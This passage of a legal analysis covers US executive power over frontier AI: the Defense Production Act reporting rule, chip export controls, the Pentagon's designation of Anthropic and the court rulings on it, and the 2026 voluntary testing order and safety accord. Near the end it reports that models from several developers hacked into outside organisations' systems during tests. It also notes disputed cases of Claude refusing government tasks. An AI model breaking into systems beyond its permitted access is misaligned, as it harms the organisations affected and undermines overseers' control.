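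If Commerce had finalised the rule, revoking Biden's order would not have repealed it, because Commerce already had the information-gathering power under a 2012 executive order. But public comments closed only on 11 October 2024, and any final rule after that would have been recent enough for the new Congress to void under the Congressional Review Act.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

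The act originally gave the president seven sets of powers. Congress let four expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The government can still require companies to put its defence contracts first, and it can pay them to expand production. The third surviving part of the act contains general provisions, including the power to gather information.

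Under that power, the president may obtain information from "any person" and require reports and records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act. The power expressly covers "industry studies" of how well American industry can support the national defence. The act defines national defence to include military production, homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity".

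Commerce has mostly used the power to survey industries that matter to the military. The armed services, NASA or another agency asks for a study, and companies answer questions about their employees, suppliers, finances, production and research. The results show where manufacturing capacity is declining. In November 2026, for example, Commerce and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what was holding back industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America.

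A survey of this kind covers what an industry can supply. Biden's reporting rule also covered what a product might do in the wrong hands, and it had no end date. The best legal challenge is based on these two differences.

### The case on the words alone

Objections published at the time were mostly about policy. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, said Biden had used a "Cold War–era law" in an order driven by much broader concerns such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses. This is true of the order as a whole, but the reporting rule did not require companies to report on discrimination or jobs.

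A developer's lawyers would do better to rely on the requirement that the information help administer the act. If no official plans to buy a model, prioritise a contract for one or subsidise its production, there seems to be nothing to administer. The reports would then serve general oversight of AI, which the act never mentions. The lawyers would add that Congress removed the act's most intrusive controls over private business in 1953, and that officials should not use the information clause to recreate supervision of an industry.

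Commerce defended the reporting requirement in the proposed rule itself, arguing that manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software, and that the defence industry will need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive. It said officials therefore needed to know which companies could build these models, whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. Officials also needed, it argued, to prepare the industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

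Most of this is convincing. Asking who can train a large model, and on what hardware, is much like asking which shipyards can build a submarine. Any careful buyer would ask a supplier about reliability and security. The demand for test results on biological weapons is harder to justify this way. Commerce reasoned that the results would show whether the government should invest in countering a dangerous capability, so the connection to the act depends on an investment that may never happen.

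The government has a more direct argument in the act's definition of national defence, which Congress expanded long after 1950 to include the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that can find flaws in a power grid's software plainly matters to that protection, whether or not the Pentagon buys it. The expansion also makes it misleading to treat the act as a relic of the Korean War.

The rule's lack of an end date is a less serious problem than it first appears. A quarterly reporting duty doesn't fit the word "study" well, even though Commerce called it an "ongoing assessment". But the act also covers uses other than studies, and its power to require "the keeping of such records" suggests that Congress expected some duties to continue. The phrase "in his discretion" also supports the rule, because even after *Loper Bright* judges respect a choice that Congress expressly left to the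 executive.

The Supreme Court has long given agencies wide latitude to demand information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), it upheld an order requiring salt producers to file reports with the Federal Trade Commission. The Court held that an agency may demand information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The bureau's fourth subject is the most vulnerable under this test because "other information" about "risks" could mean almost anything. A judge could limit it to questions related to the other three and uphold the rest.

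The rule also had some drafting and procedural defects. The duty to notify applied to any training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if the resulting model did not meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Commerce also planned to rely on an existing approval for industrial surveys under the Paperwork Reduction Act. A developer could have argued that approval for ordinary surveys did not cover permanent reporting on AI safety, and the Act protects people from penalties for ignoring a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number. Commerce would also have had to give a reasoned answer to significant comments, such as Omaar's on thresholds, or risk a court striking down the rule as arbitrary. Commerce could have fixed all of these defects before publishing the final version.

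### Whether the reporting duty is a major question

Under the major questions doctrine, the challenger would first have to persuade the court that the power was major. Cost would not help the challenger show this, because at $1,000 an hour, 5,000 hours of work would come to $5 million a year, about one ten-thousandth of the nearly $50 billion at stake in the pandemic eviction case.

The challenger would therefore ask the court to consider the scope of the power claimed rather than the cost of complying with the rule. If a president may demand permanent reports on any product that could affect national defence, very few industries are exempt. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a similar complaint, calling the act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Congress had also debated AI for years without requiring developers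 to file such reports.

This argument has some force, but much of the breadth comes from Congress, which wrote "any person" into the act and let the president judge the need for information. A duty to report also leaves the important decisions with the company. The proposed rule did not make developers wait for the bureau's reply before training or releasing a model, and the act generally required the government to keep their answers confidential. The tariffs and the Clean Power Plan, by contrast, would have changed what people paid for goods or how the country produced its electricity.

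Past practice, which helped decide the two vaccination cases of 2022, favours the government on balance. Commerce has long surveyed industry under the same clause, and its rule would have joined the existing regulations on industrial surveys. But earlier surveys did not cover whether a product might escape human control, and the bureau's experience is in supply chains and export controls. Biden's order partly dealt with this by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of Commerce that specialises in technical standards, write the guidance on red-team tests.

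A court would probably conclude that the reporting duty did not raise a major question. If it did, the government would need clear authorization from Congress. Some of the four considerations Justice Kavanaugh listed in the tariff case would support the government, and others would not. A reader in 1950 would have expected the president to demand reports from industry, and earlier administrations did so. Commerce's mission covers industrial capacity better than AI safety. The clause on information is also a supporting provision, although officials use it regularly.

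The government's main advantage at this stage is that the act expressly authorises the president to "require such reports". In the tariff case, the government had to argue that the word "regulate" included a power to tax. Even Justice Gorsuch, who wants Congress to speak clearly, might accept the reporting language as sufficient for questions about industrial capacity and security. He would have more reason to object to the weapons tests, because the act explicitly authorises reports but doesn't explicitly mention that purpose.

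Invoking national security would not be enough for the government to win. Kavanaugh would exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine, but this duty fell on American companies working at home. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even to keep weapons production going during the Korean War. The government would have to rely mainly on the statute, and it would probably win on most of the reporting duty.

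### If the government required tests or approval

Biden's order did not make clear whether developers had to test their models or only report test results. Until the new guidance on red-team tests was ready, a developer had to report any relevant tests it "has conducted", so a company that had run none apparently had nothing to submit. After that, it had to report how its models performed in tests based on the guidance. The Mercatus Center described these provisions as requiring testing as well as reporting. The better reading is that they required only reporting, since the order called for "information, reports, or records", but a final rule could have settled the question in one sentence.

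The ambiguity matters because the government's case weakens quickly once a developer has to do more than hand over what it knows.

| | Reporting | Mandatory testing | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest words in the act | "Require such reports" | "Inspection" of "premises or property" | None |
| Closest earlier practice | Industrial surveys | Quality checks on defence purchases | None under this act |
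| Effect on the developer | Paperwork | Extra cost and possible delay | The government can block the product |
| Is it a major question? | Probably not | Quite possibly | Almost certainly |
| Likely result | Mostly upheld | Struck down, except perhaps for models the government buys | Struck down |

The government's best argument for mandatory testing would be that a model is a company's property and that officials inspect it by running it. This argument would be stronger if government staff did the testing than if the company had to design and pay for new experiments. But "property" comes at the end of a list in the act that begins with books and records, which suggests that Congress meant inspections of what already exists. The inspection must also help administer the act, which is easy to show for a model the Air Force intends to buy but much harder for one that a company sells only to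 the public.

A general testing duty would also look more like a major question. It could delay every frontier release, and Commerce could not point to a history of ordering companies to conduct safety experiments on civilian products. A court might still avoid the major questions doctrine by holding that a power to obtain information does not include a power to make companies generate it.

A rule requiring government approval before a model's release would fail more readily than the reporting rule. The Defense Production Act's provisions on information don't let officials forbid a sale, so even Justice Kagan, who did not rely on the major questions doctrine in the tariff case, would have little reason to uphold such a rule. The government might turn to its power under the act to prioritise its own contracts, but that would only get its orders filled first. That power also requires a finding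 that the material is "scarce and critical", which would be hard to show for a finished model because the developer can copy it as often as it likes.

The government could not make such a scheme lawful by calling it a report. Suppose Commerce required developers to submit their test results and then wait until officials declared the submission complete. If officials could keep asking questions indefinitely, they would in effect control the release date, and a court would probably treat the rule as a licensing requirement. A notice period that ended automatically after 30 days would be easier to defend, but the act contains no provision for a waiting period either.

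### The act's expiry date

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the exceptions, and the power to gather information is not among them. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950 but has let it lapse twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. If Commerce's rule had been in force, reports would have been due on 15 October 2025, during the second lapse.

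Congress then extended the Defense Production Act to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a temporary funding bill, moved the date to 11 December. The bill became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had not passed another funding extension by 30 November. The White House had reportedly suggested extending funding until 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. Unless a new funding extension or a separate bill renews the act, a quarterly report due on 15 January 2027 would have no legal basis.

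These short extensions add little to the argument that Congress has approved the act's use for AI. Congress sometimes endorses an agency's reading of a statute by re-enacting the statute after the agency has adopted that reading. But all of these extensions came after Trump had revoked Biden's order, so there was no AI reporting duty in force for Congress to endorse.

A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would renew the expiring powers for longer, until September 2031. It would raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000 and ban the government from using this power to collect sensitive personal data. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology that must consider AI, among other fields. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

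The subcommittee would help a future government argue that AI belongs within the act's concerns. But its job would be to analyse how technology affects national defence, not to supervise developers. Congress could settle the dispute over reporting by adding a sentence to the bill that authorises Commerce to collect safety and security reports on frontier models.

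## US security powers: the AI chip export rule and the Anthropic designation

Congress has given the executive some explicit security powers and partly protected them from court review. An AI measure based on one of these powers avoids many of the legal problems that Biden's reporting rule faced under the Defense Production Act. In May 2025, the Trump administration abandoned a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips four months after its publication, even though hardly anyone could have challenged it in court. In 2026, two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon could designate the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

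### The AI Diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Earlier chip controls had mainly targeted China and a limited group of other countries. The new rule required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

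Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, were largely exempt from the chip export rule. The Commerce Department would normally refuse licences for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Most countries, including India, Poland and Israel, fell between these groups and could each import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. Small orders did not count towards this cap, and a cloud company could exceed it if it met security standards and kept most of its computing power in the US and allied countries.

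The rule also put the first US export controls on model weights. The controls covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the reporting rule, unless the developer had published the weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

### How the export statute limits lawsuits

Commerce issued the AI chip export rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which expressly lets the executive require licences for exports that affect national security or foreign policy. Unlike the Defense Production Act, it has no expiry date. It also exempts nearly everything Commerce does under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review.

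Commerce therefore did not have to publish a proposal and answer comments before the chip rule took effect, although it did invite comments afterwards. The exemption from judicial review matters more. If a chip maker could prove that Commerce had no evidence for the 50,000 figure, or for treating Poland differently from Germany, a court would normally strike down the rule as arbitrary, but here it could not use that ground.

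Constitutional challenges remain possible because courts assume that Congress has not barred them unless a statute clearly does so. A developer could argue that controls on model weights restrict speech, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code because people do not read them to learn what someone thinks. The exemption for published weights would also help the government, because it left developers free to publish.

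A challenger could also argue that the rule was ultra vires (beyond the agency's legal powers), but the Supreme Court has made this argument very difficult where Congress has excluded ordinary judicial review. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Court limited such claims to cases where an agency acts entirely outside its powers and contrary to a specific statutory prohibition. A textile company had already failed with a similar claim under the export statute in *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), after Commerce restricted its access to American goods over alleged forced labour.

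Finally, an exporter could ship chips without a licence and contest the penalty, since the statute guarantees a hearing before Commerce imposes a civil fine. Few companies would risk it, because wilful violations can lead to prison.

The major questions doctrine would probably not have changed the outcome. The tariff decision left the doctrine's role in foreign affairs unsettled, and this statute directly authorises licence requirements for exports. But the power covers only exports, which include sending weights abroad and giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the US. It would not let Commerce decide whether a developer may release a model to Americans.

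### Rescission after four months

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI chip export rule. It told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement. The department said the rule would have burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

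The protection from lawsuits made the rule easier to abandon. The export statute exempted Trump's officials from the public consultation and court review that usually accompany a repeal, as it had exempted Biden's officials when they made the rule. Companies and campaign groups that wanted to keep the chip caps had almost no legal way to defend them.

Timing and politics also contributed to the rule's short life. Nvidia had opposed it publicly, few companies had yet spent money on complying, and its worldwide caps had few defenders in the new government. Commerce's 2022 chip controls on China, which rest on the same statute, had supporters in both parties and outlasted the change of president, although both administrations have revised them.

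The measures that followed were narrower and depended more on individual negotiations. With the rescission, Commerce published guidance warning companies about Huawei's AI chips and the diversion of American chips to China. The administration negotiated large chip sales with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It had already told Nvidia by letter in April 2025 that the company needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The government granted the licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue.

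That payment looks legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export statute bars fees for licence applications. However, a company that has just obtained a valuable licence has little reason to challenge the payment in court.

In January 2026 Commerce issued a formal rule allowing case-by-case approval of chip sales to China, including Nvidia's more powerful H200. Among other conditions, the chips had to undergo independent testing in the United States. A separate presidential proclamation imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, which would include those arriving for testing. The government could thus collect its share as an import tax under a tariff statute.

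### How the Pentagon designated Anthropic

The Anthropic designation is an order against one company, not a delegated rule. But most executive pressure on frontier developers may take this form, since there are few developers and the government is a large customer. Unlike the chip rule, the designation has also produced two full court rulings on how much a court will defer when officials say a developer threatens national security.

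US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's contract terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

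On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal paperwork followed on 3 March.

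Hegseth relied on two separate statutes, section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code. Both let him exclude a supplier if he determines in writing that this is necessary to reduce supply-chain risk and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ in other respects:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
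| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding functions, or otherwise *subverting* a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding functions, extracting data, or otherwise *manipulating* a product |
| Who can use it | The Pentagon, for national security systems | Federal agencies, for information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required beforehand, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
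| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Congress sent challenges under section 4713 directly to the appeals court. It filed both on 9 March.

### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She considered the section 3252 designation together with the posts by Trump and Hegseth. Her main finding was that all three were retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

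To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The company had argued publicly about the limits of military AI, which Lin treated as speech on a matter of great public importance. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect. Lin relied largely on officials' words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and the four-page memorandum justifying the designation said the risk grew when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

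The government then had to prove it would have acted the same way without the speech. It argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have raised the same concerns even if the company had stayed silent. Lin found no evidence for this. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance and recorded no supply-chain concern. The government also said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the real concern, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have prevented the designation.

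Courts usually give the government more freedom to respond to a contractor's speech than to a private citizen's. Lin held that this leeway did not apply because the orders went far beyond ending a contract, and that the government would have lost even if it had.

The designation also failed under section 3252 itself. Lin read the statute's definition as covering covert acts such as hacking, and found that an open disagreement about contract terms did not make a supplier an "adversary". The memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But it was undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before use. The government's lawyers then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, and Lin replied that many defence software suppliers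 could pose that risk.

Procedural failures also weakened the government's case. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither he nor his officials discussed any. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the assessment one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. On 4 March, the day after the designation became formal, Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the security explanation was a pretext.

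She also found that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond. It had labelled an American company a security risk and taken away its right to compete for contracts without hearing from the company first or showing that the matter was too urgent to wait.

Anthropic lost its ultra vires claim against Trump's directive. Under Supreme Court precedent, a claim that a president exceeded his statutory authority is not automatically a constitutional claim, and Judge Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked constitutional authority over agencies' purchases. The directive failed in court only because it was retaliatory and denied due process. An AI developer challenging a presidential order may therefore do better by presenting evidence of motive than by arguing that the president exceeded his powers.

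The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction without cancelling it. She refused because its defects were substantive as well as procedural, and held that Anthropic was entitled both to have the designation cancelled and to an injunction. The Pentagon could still buy AI from other companies.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude presented a national security risk covered by the statute.

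Katsas relied on Anthropic's ability to shape what Claude will do. The company admits that it builds restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an ongoing military operation overseas. The majority thought these events left the Pentagon uncertain whether the model would work as needed.

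The majority found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving the company a fair chance to object. It rejected the First Amendment claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she disagreed with the majority about the statute's definition of supply-chain risk. Its summary says she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this is evidently a mistake, since that was the majority's view. At the hearing in May, she had said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic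 blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

### Why the two courts disagreed

#### Statutory text

The two rulings on statutory authority could both be correct. Anthropic is plainly a "person", and showing that a person may "manipulate" a product takes far less evidence than showing that an adversary may "subvert" a system. Congress could have reused the older wording in the 2018 act but chose broader terms, and courts normally assume such changes are deliberate.

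The majority's reading still has a problem, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and maliciously introduced functions, which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. If the phrase also covers restrictions that a supplier announces openly, it could apply to ordinary product design and to cloud companies that block certain uses in their terms of service. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the legislative history points to different threats. The CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

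#### Deference on security

Both courts accepted that judges should defer to the executive on national security, but they applied deference at different points. Before deferring to officials' predictions, Lin asked whether evidence supported them, and she found none that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably worry that Claude might not perform, a question that is much easier to answer in the government's favour.

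Its judges had already signalled this approach in April, when they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI purchases during an active conflict.

The disagreement is partly about whether an AI model is a fixed product or a changing one. Lin emphasised that a deployed copy of Claude cannot change. Katsas was more concerned about the next version, and Axios reported that he told Anthropic's lawyer AI in three months would be "totally different" from today's. His concern was reasonable, because the Pentagon will want newer models and cannot fully inspect how they make decisions. But it can test them and refuse to install them, so the speed of change does not show why it had to exclude the company immediately.

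Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes the best practical case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a critical supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, a weaker reason to stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, and no reason to stop the Treasury from using it for office tasks.

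#### Evidence of motive

The rulings are hardest to reconcile on the First Amendment, because both courts were reviewing the same dispute and determinations that Hegseth signed on the same day. The courts defined Anthropic's speech differently. The D.C. Circuit considered the company's general support for AI regulation, which it had expressed for years without punishment. Lin considered the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, and the punishment came a day after that criticism.

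Lin's case was also harder for the government because it included the posts by Trump and Hegseth as official acts in their own right, and a ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic that served no obvious procurement purpose. The section 4713 exclusion, taken alone, looks more like a customer rejecting a supplier's terms. Even so, the majority's explanation fits the memorandum poorly, because the memorandum cited the contract terms but also counted the company's statements to the press as a reason the risk had increased.

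The D.C. Circuit and Lin also treated the factual record differently. The D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusals of government tasks against Anthropic. Lin had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, but the company's chief executive told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

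### What the rulings allow the government to do

The D.C. Circuit's decision gives agencies considerable power as buyers, so a developer that wants government contracts may have to accept terms that no regulator could impose on it by rule. The decision does not let agencies regulate what the developer sells to everyone else. Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic came closest to such regulation, and the government conceded in California that no statute authorised it. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* reports that the government's lawyers also told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

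This distinction would matter if an administration tried to enforce safety standards through procurement. It could probably refuse to buy models that had not passed certain tests. Using a supply-chain designation to punish a developer for skipping those tests in its consumer products would be much riskier, especially if officials had attacked the company's politics first.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. That argument has some support from an August ruling in a case brought by the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, in which a panel of the same court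 held that the Pentagon should have heard the company before labelling it a Chinese military company.

The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under section 4713, even though Lin found the parallel designation unconstitutional. If the full court decides that "manipulate" requires a hostile act, Anthropic could win on the statute alone, and the judges would not have to decide whether the Pentagon had punished it for speaking.

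## US executive orders on voluntary model testing and state AI laws

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because a procurement statute gave it some choice over its suppliers. No statute clearly lets a president make a developer hand over an unreleased model for testing. A president can still instruct federal agencies, invite companies to cooperate, decide what the government buys, and have the Justice Department sue under existing law.

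President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws that he considers too burdensome. Another order, from June 2026, invites developers to share their most capable models with the government before release. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord promising internal controls and outside audits. None of the three documents compels a developer to do anything or cancels a state law by itself, but they have had more practical effect than this suggests.

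### What the June 2026 order says

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for the developers of such models.

Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners, who get early access so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure. The order places the 30 days before release to the partners, though some accounts describe them as a review before public release. It does not say how long the partners should have a model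 before the public gets it.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model is covered, and may have to ask the government even if the model turns out to be exempt.

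The order sets no penalty for refusing. Section 3(c) adds that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This gives developers limited protection, because it governs only how officials read section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue an agency merely for ignoring section 3(c).

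Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order reduced the limit to 30 days. The only other notable change that BGR, a lobbying firm, found was that it added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted. BGR's managing director Sean Cooksey concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because the signed order was practically the same document. This is mostly right, although 60 fewer days matter a great deal to a company that releases a new model every few months.

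### How voluntary the testing has been

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A senior NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

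Developers already had a reason to cooperate. In June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The export statute does not cover a release to Americans, but it does cover access by foreign nationals in the US, and a company that serves millions of people online cannot easily check everyone's nationality. An export restriction can therefore take a model off the domestic market too.

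On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plan at the government's request. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues from these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. It says the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer. The order of events supports this, since OpenAI almost certainly knew what had happened to its main rival two weeks earlier. But two episodes in one month, both before the framework existed, do not show how the government treats a company that simply declines.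 The think tank also accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, because the model's hacking abilities were a real security concern.

A Commerce rule requiring approval before release would have needed clear authorization from Congress. OpenAI's agreement produced a similar delay without any rule for a court to review.

### The September accord and its deadlines

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Four of the executives were chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both had joined the non-binding commitments that President Biden obtained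 from seven companies in July 2023 (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #16*).

The accord calls for four layers of controls. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

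The clause on hacking reflects recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord had no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

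| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

These are mostly deadlines for setting things up. A company can meet the second one by signing a contract with an auditor, and the auditor has no deadline to finish. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so two auditors could approve very different precautions. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting.

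### What keeps a company to its word

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which concedes that it is not legally binding. The companies nevertheless have several reasons to keep their promises.

One source of government leverage is federal business. The commitments do not mention procurement, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic leaves the Pentagon wide discretion to reject a supplier it distrusts. Emil Michael, who wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines. A company that wants military contracts would be unwise to miss those deadlines. The government has much less of this leverage over a developer that sells mainly to consumers.

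Companies also worry about customers and investors. Anthropic warns in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and a company that tells investors this needs to appear careful. But concern for reputation restrains a company only if outsiders can see what it does. They will know by January whether it has hired an auditor, but may never learn what the auditor found. Internal checks have limits too. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

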